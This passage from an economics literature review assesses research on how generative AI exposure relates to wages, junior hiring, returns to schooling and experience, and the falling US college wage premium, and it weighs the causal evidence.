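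This conflicts with the 7.5 percent fall that Azar and colleagues report for junior starting pay. Payroll records are the better measure in one respect, because they show what employers paid, while Revelio's starting wages are estimates. But the payroll comparison uses base salary, which leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, and these matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. It also covers all industries and doesn't compare occupations within the same firm. Posted wages, which don't depend on Revelio's model, fell as well. The disagreement about young new hires is therefore unresolved.

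The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in a large official household survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. Azar and colleagues found the largest falls in pay in these industries, so lower pay and fewer jobs for beginners may be occurring together.

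### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they use AI, whereas the American studies infer its effect from what it could do. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

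At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet the estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all centred on zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result holds for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1 percent and put the average time saving at 3 percent. If employers passed on a third of that saving, pay would rise by 1 percent, which the newer estimates cannot rule out.

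Most AI users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new work such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work, where formal qualifications matter less. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but people usually change occupation when a better-paid job comes up, with or without AI.

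These null results don't contradict a fall in pay across exposed occupations, because the study compares workers who use chatbots with workers who don't. If chatbots made an accountant's routine work easy and the going rate for accountants fell by 5 percent, accountants who use them and those who don't would both earn 5 percent less, and the comparison would show no effect. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, before most of the fall in American starting wages.

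Humlum and Vestergaard found the same drop in young employment in Denmark's exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that had encouraged chatbot use. This makes it harder to attribute the drop to AI, because if AI were replacing beginners directly, those workplaces should have cut back more. Firms that haven't adopted AI may still hire fewer beginners because they expect to adopt it or are losing business to competitors that use it, but these data don't directly support either explanation.

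### Occupations that reward experience

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026) compares wage growth since late 2022 with AI exposure in 205 US occupations. On average, wages grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations.

Davis then added an interaction term. For each occupation he calculated the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. It ranges from under 10 percent for fast-food cooks to over 100 percent for lawyers, with a median of 40. The effect of one standard deviation more AI exposure on wage growth depends on it:

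| Occupation's experience premium | Change in wage growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| Median (40 percent) | −0.05 |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 |

On the same straight line, the effect turns positive at an experience premium of about 49 percent. Davis, like Levy Yeyati and colleagues, distinguishes textbook knowledge, which AI can supply, from judgement. In an occupation where experience adds little, AI can replace both beginners and veterans.

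Davis's flat average and the falls that Azar and colleagues report are closer than they seem. Without reweighting, the official data that Azar and colleagues use show a fall of only about 1.3 percent. They also compare occupations within a few office industries, while Davis compares jobs across the whole economy and uses the exposure index by Felten and co-authors. Both studies found that pay held up better for experienced people in exposed work, though Davis's result is about kinds of occupation and doesn't follow individual workers as they gain experience.

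### A study in which low earners lose most

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the asset manager Apollo, measured exposure by actual use of Claude rather than potential use. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on the Anthropic Economic Index. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower, with no detectable change in employment. The reduction was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 percent among service workers. The study found no detectable reduction among top earners.

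Edlich and Slok describe the 6.7 percent as a decline in wage growth, but their other figures fit a fall in the level of pay better. They estimate a total loss of 28 billion dollars a year across 5.8 million workers, or about 4,800 dollars each, which is 6.7 percent of a salary of about 72,000 dollars.

If these results are right, AI has widened the gap between high and low earners in exposed work, the opposite of what a model in which AI replaces only graduates predicts. The figure for service workers deserves little weight, because the 321 occupations include only some service jobs, few of which involve much use of Claude, and a loss of a quarter of pay within two years would be visible in ordinary wage statistics. The comparison also controls only for fixed differences between occupations and for changes common to all occupations in a year, not for changes specific to an industry. Low-paid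 workers in restaurants and care got unusually large raises when employers struggled to find staff after the pandemic, so low-paid workers in exposed jobs would appear to fall behind even if AI had no effect on their pay.

### Did AI cause the changes?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and several of those differences began to matter at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

People can do many exposed jobs from home. Remote work may make it harder to train beginners, and so reduce hiring of juniors in the same occupations where AI would. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work weakens the link between AI exposure and the hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and found that the link remained. Controlling for remote work reduces their estimate of the relative fall in young workers' employment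 in the most exposed fifth of occupations from 18 to 15 percent, and the fall also appears in occupations that people can't do from home. Dropping the remote-work control changes the pay estimates by Azar and colleagues only a little, and in opposite directions in their two datasets. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in pay.

**Interest rates and the technology slump.** Technology companies faced higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and a 2022 tax change that made them deduct software developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that some industries and firms are more sensitive to such shocks, and that their response could look like an effect of AI.

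Azar and colleagues first respond by comparing occupations within the same firm and year, which removes shocks to the whole firm. That doesn't help if higher interest rates make a firm cut back on programmers more than on receptionists, so they also compare workers within the same detailed occupation and year. An official occupation code can cover several more specific jobs, some more exposed than others, and firms employ them in different proportions. Pay fell more in the firms with the more exposed mix. The average coefficient on exposure goes from −0.14 to between −0.21 and −0.26, so the fall gets larger with stricter comparisons. This is their best evidence against shocks that hit whole occupations, but it relies on small differences in job mix. The pay figures are also Revelio's estimates from job titles and other details, so errors in how Revelio classifies jobs could affect both the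 measured job mix and the pay estimates.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation. The gap in young workers' employment kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, and the fall in starting wages in exposed jobs was much larger in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023. The early part of the fall in pay, which affected all ranks alike, fits the interest-rate explanation better than the later part does.

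Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly records of unemployment benefits to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 groups of occupations. In exposed groups, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect of exposure after the release was large, but it was no longer significant when they let that effect vary with interest rates. They also followed 10.6 million graduates through their online profiles and found that, even before the release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

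This objection to using ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment is serious for unemployment and hiring but weaker for pay. Azar and colleagues' data show no relative fall in pay in exposed occupations from 2021 to 2022, and Frank and colleagues' test of interest rates concerns unemployment, not wages. Frank and colleagues' pay results even point towards an effect of AI. Before the release, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with first-job pay 0.089 standard deviations higher. Afterwards this advantage was 0.027, a drop of about 70 percent. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that language models can do lost less of it in exposed jobs, which Frank and colleagues take as a sign that such education kept its value. However, both studies use pay figures from Revelio's model, so Frank and colleagues' results don't independently confirm those of Azar and colleagues.

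Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT but dispute that this explains the later fall. In their data, employment of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose 13 points above its earlier level during the pandemic, returned to that level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points below it. If the decline were only the end of a hiring boom, it should have stopped in 2022.

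Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation has a much larger effect. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample, it halves the relative fall in young workers' employment, from 18 to 9 percent. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, the fall shrinks from 19 to 6 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Exposure and education overlap so much that no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. If demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, the fall would therefore look like an effect of exposure. But if AI reduces demand for what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range, though a wide one.

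Average pay changes when the mix of workers changes, even if no individual's pay does. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at 50,000 dollars and ten seniors at 100,000, so the average is 75,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and ends up with five, the average rises 11 percent, to about 83,300 dollars. Davis found that average pay in computer systems design grew by 16.7 percent after the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while employment in the industry fell by 5 percent. Some of that pay growth may come from a smaller share of beginners among the workers.

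This kind of selection hides falls in pay, so it can help explain why some studies find none, but it can't easily explain the fall that Azar and colleagues find. They also control for the sex, race, education and experience of new hires, which changes their average coefficient only from −0.140 to −0.132. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address the problem by looking separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Neither approach accounts for ability that isn't in the records. If firms hire fewer beginners but choose better ones, starting pay will understate how far pay has fallen for beginners of the same ability.

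### Extra pay for AI skills

News reports often cite another figure, the pay premium for AI skills in job advertisements, which the consulting firm PwC has put at more than 50 percent. Researchers find smaller premiums when they compare similar jobs. Azar and colleagues found that new hires who list generative AI skills on their profiles earn starting pay about 8 to 9 percent higher than others in the same firm, occupation and city.

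The measured premium for AI skills depends heavily on which jobs are compared. In an invented example, top firms pay 150,000 dollars for a job, ordinary firms pay 100,000, and AI skills add 8 percent at both. If 80 percent of the jobs that ask for AI skills are at top firms, those jobs pay 151,200 dollars on average. If only 20 percent of the other jobs are at top firms, they pay 110,000 on average. The raw premium is then 37 percent, although the skills add only 8 percent. Even the 8 to 9 percent estimate may be too high, because people who learn a new tool early may differ from their colleagues in ways that employers would pay for anyway.

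The AI-skill premium compares people with and without AI skills, who may all be graduates in the same occupation. It can therefore rise while the skill premium, graduates' pay relative to everyone else's, falls. Azar and colleagues found a similar pattern within firms. People who listed AI skills earned more than their coworkers, but starting pay was lower in groups where more people had such skills, by about 1.5 percent for every 10 percentage points in their share.

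## The return to schooling and experience in exposed occupations

Levy Yeyati and colleagues provide the most direct test so far of whether AI has changed the price of skill. They use American survey data through June 2026 to compare people with more and less schooling and experience in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release.

### Why the two returns could move apart

Their model divides a worker's knowledge into two kinds. Codified knowledge (E) is what people can write down and teach, and schooling supplies it. Practice-based knowledge (T) comes from doing the job, as when a caseworker learns which clients need closer follow-up. AI supplies codified knowledge of its own (M), and the model treats this as a perfect substitute for the worker's:

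Z = E + M

output = [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Pay is proportional to output, and ρ measures how easily codified knowledge and practice replace each other. Let θ be the percentage by which output rises when Z rises by 1 percent. If another year of school raises E by λ percent, it raises Z by only λ × E/Z percent, because AI's contribution doesn't grow with the worker's schooling. So

return to schooling = θ × (E/Z) × λ

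Without AI, E/Z is 1, and it falls as M grows. If ρ is positive, θ also rises, but always by a smaller percentage than E/Z falls. The return to schooling therefore drops for any value of ρ.

In a hypothetical case with ρ at zero and α at one half, pay is proportional to √(Z × T). A worker with 12 years of schooling has 100 units of codified knowledge, and one with 16 years has 182. The second earns 30 log points more, or 7.5 for each extra year. If AI gives both workers 10 more units, they have 110 and 192, and the gap shrinks to 27.9 log points, or 7.0 a year. Their pay rises by 4.9 and 2.7 percent respectively, so the return to schooling can fall without anyone's pay falling.

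The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone gets the same help from AI. If the graduate knew better what to ask and got 20 units of help while the other worker got 10, the gap would grow slightly, to 30.4 log points.

The return to experience has two parts:

return to experience = (1 − θ) × g − obsolescence

Here g is the percentage by which another year of work increases practice-based knowledge, and obsolescence is the value a year of experience loses because AI replaces older routines. If codified knowledge and practice are complements (ρ below zero), more codified knowledge makes practice more valuable and raises 1 − θ. Beginners' returns then rise most, because people learn fastest at the start of a career.

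Suppose 1 − θ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and obsolescence lowers the value of each year of experience by 0.16 log points. For someone with three years of experience, whose next year adds 21 percent to practice-based knowledge, the return rises by 0.02 × 21 − 0.16 = 0.26 log points. For someone with 25 years, whose next year adds 2 percent, the return falls by 0.12 log points. These numbers are chosen to match the estimates below, and with other choices the return could rise throughout the career or fall throughout it. The pattern in the return to experience is therefore a weaker test of the model than the return to schooling.

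### The fall in the return to schooling

Levy Yeyati and colleagues use the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from January 2018 onward. They rank occupations by the general AI score of Felten and co-authors, which predates ChatGPT. They then compare the top quarter, which includes software developers, accountants, lawyers and secretaries, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers. The main regression covers about 316,000 pay records in 253 occupations and compares people with different schooling in the same occupation.

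| Return to a year of schooling, log points | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 7.48 | 6.94 | −0.54 |
| Least exposed quarter | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The difference between the two changes is −0.55, with a standard error of 0.19. German records from before ChatGPT showed no clear change of this kind, but few workplaces used AI then.

The return to a year of schooling in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points, or 2.2 log points for a four-year degree. Four years of schooling used to go with about 35 percent higher pay in these occupations (exp(4 × 0.0748) ≈ 1.35), and now go with about 32 percent. If a worker without the degree earns 25 dollars an hour, a colleague with it now earns about 70 cents an hour less than at the old return. The 95 percent range for the 2.2-point decline is 0.7 to 3.7 log points. The calculation gives every year of schooling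 the same value, although years of college pay much more than earlier years.

These figures leave out much of what a degree is worth, because one of its main benefits is access to better-paid occupations. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues no longer restrict the comparison to workers in the same occupation, and drop their controls for workers' characteristics, the return in exposed jobs before ChatGPT is 11.5 log points per year of schooling. The estimated fall after ChatGPT is 0.34 log points, with a standard error of 0.23, so it could be zero.

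### How far the checks support an effect of AI

The table gives the main estimate and several alternatives in log points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns show the change in the value of one more year of experience.

| Version | Return to schooling | Experience, at 3 years | Experience, at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 (0.19) | 0.26 (0.10) | −0.12 (0.04) |
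| False release date, January 2020 | −0.02 (0.22) | −0.06 (0.12) | 0.06 (0.04) |
| Without computing occupations | −0.49 (0.20) | 0.28 (0.10) | −0.11 (0.04) |
| Own skill returns for each occupation | −0.58 (0.17) | 0.26 (0.09) | −0.11 (0.04) |
| Second-lowest against lowest quarter of exposure | −0.49 (0.18) | 0.03 (0.07) | −0.01 (0.03) |
| Same pay cap in all years | −0.53 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.10) | −0.12 (0.04) |
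| Capped pay at face value | −0.09 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.10) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| Exposure score by Eloundou and co-authors | −0.42 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.08) | −0.09 (0.03) |
| Language-model part of the main score | −0.14 (0.16) | 0.33 (0.10) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| Image-generation part of the main score | −0.70 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.09) | −0.17 (0.04) |

A placebo test uses a false release date and only data from before ChatGPT. It shows no effect, so neither the pandemic nor the method produces the result. The slump in technology hiring doesn't explain it either, since the fall is almost as large when computing occupations are excluded. In the years before ChatGPT's release, the return to schooling moved in parallel in the two groups.

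The comparison between the two least exposed quarters is more troubling. Neither has much exposure to AI, yet the return to schooling, relative to the lowest quarter, fell almost as much in the second-lowest as in the most exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues answer that the gap between the two lowest quarters was already narrowing before ChatGPT and that the return to experience didn't change in the second-lowest. But when they compare each higher fifth of occupations with the bottom fifth, the falls are 0.47, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.61 log points, which don't increase steadily with exposure.

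A general decline in the value of education could produce much the same pattern. In the least exposed quarter of occupations, the return to schooling was so low to begin with that a 7 percent fall would lower it by only 0.12 log points, less than the standard error of 0.14. The data therefore can't rule out that the return fell by about 7 percent everywhere, which alone would make it fall by about 0.4 log points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

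The decline was also uneven over time. In the first year after the release, the return fell by 0.91 log points relative to the year before. The gap was 0.35 and then 0.12 in the next two years, and 1.01 from November 2025. The standard errors are about 0.33, so much of this variation could be chance, but it doesn't look like the gradual spread of a technology.

Top-coding is the largest measurement problem. The survey hides very high earnings to protect privacy. Until early 2023 it recorded any weekly pay above 2,884.61 dollars (150,000 dollars a year) as that amount. In April 2023 it began switching to the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. Top-coding affects 11.5 percent of records in the most exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the least exposed.

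Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these top-coded records as "at least the cap" and assume that log wages follow a bell curve above it. If they take the recorded amounts at face value instead, the fall in the return to schooling almost disappears. That check is too harsh, because the survey's new procedure gives all top earners the same, higher figure. Most of them are graduates, so the change raises graduates' measured pay just after ChatGPT appeared. Applying the old cap to every year is fairer and gives −0.53. The size of the fall still depends partly on an assumption about pay that the survey doesn't show. A 2026 working paper by Absawy, which they cite, uses the same survey but finds a rising education premium. The two papers handle top-coded pay differently.

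Measuring exposure with the score by Eloundou and co-authors gives a similar fall in the return to schooling. But when Levy Yeyati and colleagues rebuild the main index from its language-model part alone, the fall is small and could be zero, while the image-generation part gives the largest fall. If chatbots were lowering the value of textbook knowledge, the language-model part should show it most clearly. They call this split exploratory because the two parts overlap a great deal. A fall in the return to schooling within exposed occupations is fairly well supported, but it is much less certain that AI caused it.

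### A steeper career profile and lower pay for beginners

Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that an extra year of experience is worth more than before early in a career, about the same at 15 years of experience and less at 25. They describe this as a shift in favour of early-career workers. This can be true even though starting pay has fallen more for junior posts than for senior ones since ChatGPT, because the return to experience measures how much pay rises with each extra year, and that rise is larger when pay starts from a lower level.

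Their estimates imply that pay for a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience fell by 3.2 log points relative to the pay predicted from less exposed occupations. The rest of the table comes from combining this figure with the estimated curve.

| Years of experience | Change in the value of one more year, log points | Change in pay, log points |
|---|---|---|
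| 0 | +0.31 | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.0 |
| 15 | +0.05 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | −5.5 |

Beginners lose the most in wages, and another year of experience is worth more to them because it shrinks that loss. The loss starts to grow again at about 18 years of experience. The calculated loss for a worker with 12 years of schooling and 15 years of experience is only about 1 log point.

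Davis suggests why AI might hurt beginners and help their more experienced colleagues in the same occupation. Tasks that need textbook knowledge are the expert part of a new graduate's job but the simple part of an experienced worker's, so handing them to AI leaves the experienced worker more time for work that needs judgement.

Estimates for the first years of a career are less certain than those for the middle. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replace the simple curve with more flexible ones, the rise at three years of experience is between 0.21 and 0.37 log points, but none of these estimates is clearly different from zero. The point at which the effect turns negative also varies, from about 13 to 19 years of experience. With the exposure score by Eloundou and co-authors, the early-career rise nearly disappears. The late-career fall appears with every index, but trends before ChatGPT were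 less parallel for late-career workers.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues measure potential experience, which is age minus years of schooling minus six. Someone who spent ten years driving a truck and then became an accountant therefore counts as an accountant with at least ten years of experience. If firms have also become choosier about the beginners they hire, the survey will understate how far beginners' pay has fallen.

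### Advertised pay in Beijing

There is little evidence from outside the United States. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, studied nearly 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models rate the exposure of 1,605 occupations, matched each advertisement to an occupation, and averaged exposure, advertised pay and required education for each neighbourhood in the city.

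They then regressed log pay on exposure, education and the interaction between them, all in standard deviations. At average education, one standard deviation more exposure goes with 0.800 more log pay. The interaction term is −1.286, so this difference shrinks as education rises, reaching zero at about 0.6 standard deviations above average education (0.800 / 1.286) and turning negative beyond that. The direction is the same as in the American result.

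The coefficient of 0.800 is too large to believe, since it means that advertised pay is 2.2 times as high where exposure is one standard deviation higher. It probably reflects something else, perhaps neighbourhoods with very few advertisements in some years. Advertisements that mention no educational requirement also count as zero years of schooling, so a neighbourhood's average years of schooling partly reflects how employers write their advertisements.

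A second test uses the timing of ChatGPT's release. He and colleagues fix each neighbourhood's exposure at its 2018 level and control for the Chinese government's tightening of technology regulation, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. After 2022, advertised pay fell by 14 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. The fall was larger in 2023 than in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

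He and colleagues test whether that fall was greater where employers required more education. The estimate is −0.135 with a p-value of 0.178, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 18 percent of the time. They describe their results as the breakdown of skill-biased technological change, but the estimate that uses the timing can't distinguish a smaller premium for education from no change, and it describes neighbourhoods, not individual workers.

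### Graduates by field of study

Years of schooling don't distinguish an engineering degree from a literature degree. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) separate degrees by field. They score each field by the tasks AI could do in the jobs its graduates used to enter. They sort the fields into ten groups by exposure and link graduation records to employment and earnings, wherever the graduates end up working (Hill 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed fields, and nursing and education are among the least.

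In the most exposed tenth of fields, the share of graduates with a job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that roughly half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that hire these graduates, and the other half from a shift into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrink as graduates gain experience but don't disappear within the period studied. Graduates also changed jobs more often than earlier classes did, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved up.

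A 13 percent loss is much larger than the changes that Levy Yeyati and colleagues find, and the two studies cover different things. In the survey data, a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a waiter moves from the exposed group to the unexposed one, so comparing the groups doesn't capture the loss. The comparison may even understate the fall in the return to schooling, because a graduate on a waiter's pay lowers the return in the unexposed group.

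The Census study compares graduates only with each other, so it shows a change in what different degrees are worth but can't show whether graduates' premium over people who didn't go to college fell. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, combined its exposure scores with pay data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that computing graduates still earn more than those from most other fields. Because their pay started high, a large fall in it narrows the gaps among graduates.

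Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed fields were already weakening before ChatGPT's release, though they fell much further afterwards. The correction in technology hiring hit many of the same graduates, and the study can't separate its effect on earnings from that of AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the Census results, because graduates who work in restaurants count as employed, and losses in a tenth of fields can be hard to detect in an average over all fields.

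Students have started to respond. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026. Levy Yeyati and colleagues hold the supply of schooling fixed in their model, which is reasonable for a period of less than four years. If enrolment keeps falling, smaller graduating classes later in the decade will face less competition for the remaining jobs, and starting pay could recover part of its loss even if AI takes over just as much of the work.

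## The fall in the US college wage premium and AI's share of it

The US college wage premium has been falling since 2022. It is measured across the whole workforce, unlike the return to schooling within an occupation.

### The premium since 1979

American college graduates earned roughly 51 percent more per hour than other workers in 1979, according to *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026), a summary of the paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín on the personal finance site The College Investor. The premium rose quickly for the next two decades and much more slowly after 2000, and Katz finds that it stopped growing in 2015. The hourly premium fell from about 87 percent in 2022 to 78 percent in 2026, returning to its mid-1990s level.

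Other series show a somewhat different pattern after 2000. One is in *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025), a commentary by economists at the Cleveland Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank.

| Series | Groups compared | Pay | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín | bachelor's degree or more, against everyone else | hourly | peak in the mid-2010s, 87 percent in 2022, 78 percent in 2026 |
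| Cleveland Fed | the same | weekly, full-time and all year | peak above 100 percent around 2000, about 90 percent in 2022 |
| Bengali and colleagues | exactly a bachelor's degree, against exactly a high school diploma | weekly, full-time | between 67 and 80 percent, 75 percent in 2023 |

In the Cleveland Fed's series, the college wage premium began falling two decades before ChatGPT. In Bengali and colleagues' series, it drifted down until the pandemic and then rose slightly. They suggest part of the difference from other work comes from the pay data, since they infer weekly pay from annual earnings, while others use hourly pay from the monthly survey. Their data also end in 2023, so they cover only the start of the recent fall.

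Between 2022 and 2026, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 percent after inflation, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 percent. In logs, other workers' gains make up about three fifths of the fall in the premium, so any full explanation has to cover those gains as well as graduates' losses.

Unless Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín adjusted for the 2023 change in top-coding in the household survey that they and Levy Yeyati and colleagues both use, the college wage premium fell by more than 5.1 log points.

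### Falling demand for graduates

Rearranging the premium equation of the supply-and-demand model gives the change in employers' demand for graduates:

growth in relative demand = σ × growth in the premium + growth in relative supply

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín apply this accounting to a series that starts in 1914. They find that relative demand for graduates fell from 2022 to 2026, the first sustained fall in the series. The College Investor reports that it fell in every one of those years, while the number of graduates kept growing.

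The premium fell by 5.1 log points in four years, or about 1.28 a year. In a rough version of the sum, with σ at 1.62, the estimate by Autor and colleagues, the first term is −2.07. Demand therefore fell if the relative supply of graduates grew by less than 2.07 log points a year. Between 1999 and 2017 it grew by 1.96 a year. The next table keeps supply growth at 1.96 and changes only σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied change in relative demand, log points a year |
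|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.05 |
| 1.62 | −0.1 |
| 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 5 | −4.4 |

At the low end of the usual estimates, demand for graduates hardly changed and the premium fell because supply kept growing, while at the high end demand fell sharply. If supply has grown more slowly since 2022, every figure in the table would be more negative.

The Cleveland Fed economists argue for a σ of 5 because a low value implies implausible growth in graduates' productivity. Graduate labour rose from about 20 percent of other labour in the late 1960s to about 100 percent in recent years, yet the premium also rose. With a σ of 1.5, that would require graduates' productivity relative to non-graduates to have risen 48-fold since 1963. US output should then have been about six times its actual size, unless non-graduates had become far less productive. With a σ of 5, graduates' relative productivity only had to double.

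The claim that negative demand growth is unprecedented also depends on the model. Bengali and colleagues let σ and the pace of technological change vary over time, and find that demand was already pushing the premium down from about 2010. This accounting measures demand as a residual, so a higher minimum wage or salaries that lag behind inflation would also look like a fall in demand for graduates.

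### How Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín arrive at 28 percent

To estimate AI's share, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín use the exposure score by Eloundou and co-authors. In 2022 the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473, and the average non-graduate's scored 0.302. They estimate that between 2022 and 2026, pay in a fully exposed occupation fell by 8.6 log points relative to pay in an occupation with no exposure.

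Multiplying each group's average exposure by that figure gives the pay change that goes with exposure:

- graduates: 0.473 × −0.086 = −0.0407
- everyone else: 0.302 × −0.086 = −0.0260
- difference: −0.0147

The premium fell by 0.051 in total, so exposure accounts for 0.0147/0.051, or about 29 percent of the fall using these rounded figures. The paper's abstract gives roughly 28 percent, and The College Investor reports a range of 28 to 32 percent. The typical graduate has lost 1.90 dollars an hour relative to a non-graduate earning 20 dollars an hour, and exposure accounts for about 55 cents of that loss.

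AI's share of the fall is modest because many people without degrees also have exposed jobs. The two groups' exposure differs by only 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a large wage effect would change the premium only a little. For AI exposure to explain the whole fall of 0.051, full exposure would have to cut pay by 0.051/0.171, or about 30 log points.

### What the calculation assumes

The authors call their results noncausal, and the 28 percent is AI's share only if AI caused the wage effect of −0.086. The economic cycle may also have hit exposed jobs harder. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a finding by Iscenko and Curto Millet that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since peaking in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out.

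The effect of remote work on the premium is harder to separate from that of AI. Since the pandemic, about 40 percent of college-educated Americans have worked remotely, compared with under 10 percent of those with a high school education, according to Katz. If graduates accept somewhat lower pay to work from home, the premium falls, and it falls most in the desk jobs that score high on AI exposure. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in the summer of 2026 was linked to how much remote work an occupation allows.

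The estimate of AI's share is sensitive to the size of the wage effect. In Azar and colleagues' separate study of occupational pay, high exposure is associated with a fall of 4.9 percent in official data and 10.8 percent in starting wages. If half of the 8.6 log points came from causes other than AI, AI's share of the fall in the premium would be about 14 percent.

The sum also counts only effects that vary with an occupation's exposure score. If graduates who can't find work in exposed occupations apply for teaching and other less exposed graduate jobs, and this competition lowers all graduates' pay by 1 log point, AI would account for 2.5 of the 5.1 points, or nearly half. If they instead take jobs from non-graduates and lower those workers' pay by 1 log point, the premium would fall by less, and AI's share would drop to about 9 percent. A spillover that changed everyone's pay by the same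 percentage would not affect the premium.

The third assumption is that the same kinds of people hold the same kinds of jobs throughout. But *Graduating into Disruption* found that some recent graduates in exposed fields now work in restaurants and shops. Their lower pay reduces the premium, and the sum does not include this effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study in which the premium is 27 percent at age 25 and 60 percent at age 55, so a younger graduate workforce would earn a smaller premium even if nobody's pay had changed.

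Changes among non-graduates can also narrow the premium. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37 percent of workers have no bachelor's degree, and Dominski and colleagues found that the decline in young workers' employment occurred in this group. If low-paid young clerks lose their jobs and drop out of the wage data, the average pay of the remaining non-graduates rises and the premium narrows. AI would then have narrowed the premium without making any non-graduate better off.

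Finally, the calculation applies one wage effect to everyone in an occupation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the return to schooling fell within exposed occupations, which suggests that graduates lost more than non-graduates in the same occupations. If AI caused that, 28 percent is too low. These errors run in both directions, and nobody has measured most of them, so the figure is best read as the result of one reasonable set of assumptions.

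Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, gives AI even less weight, writing "I do not see AI as driving these changes". He offers no argument for this, but there are several other possible causes of the remaining 70 percent or so of the fall.

### Demand that slowed before generative AI

Bengali and colleagues fitted the supply-and-demand model to US pay from 1961 to 2023, dividing workers into 16 groups by age and sex. A version estimated only on the years up to 1996 fits those years well but later years badly, overpredicting the 2023 premium by about 25 log points.

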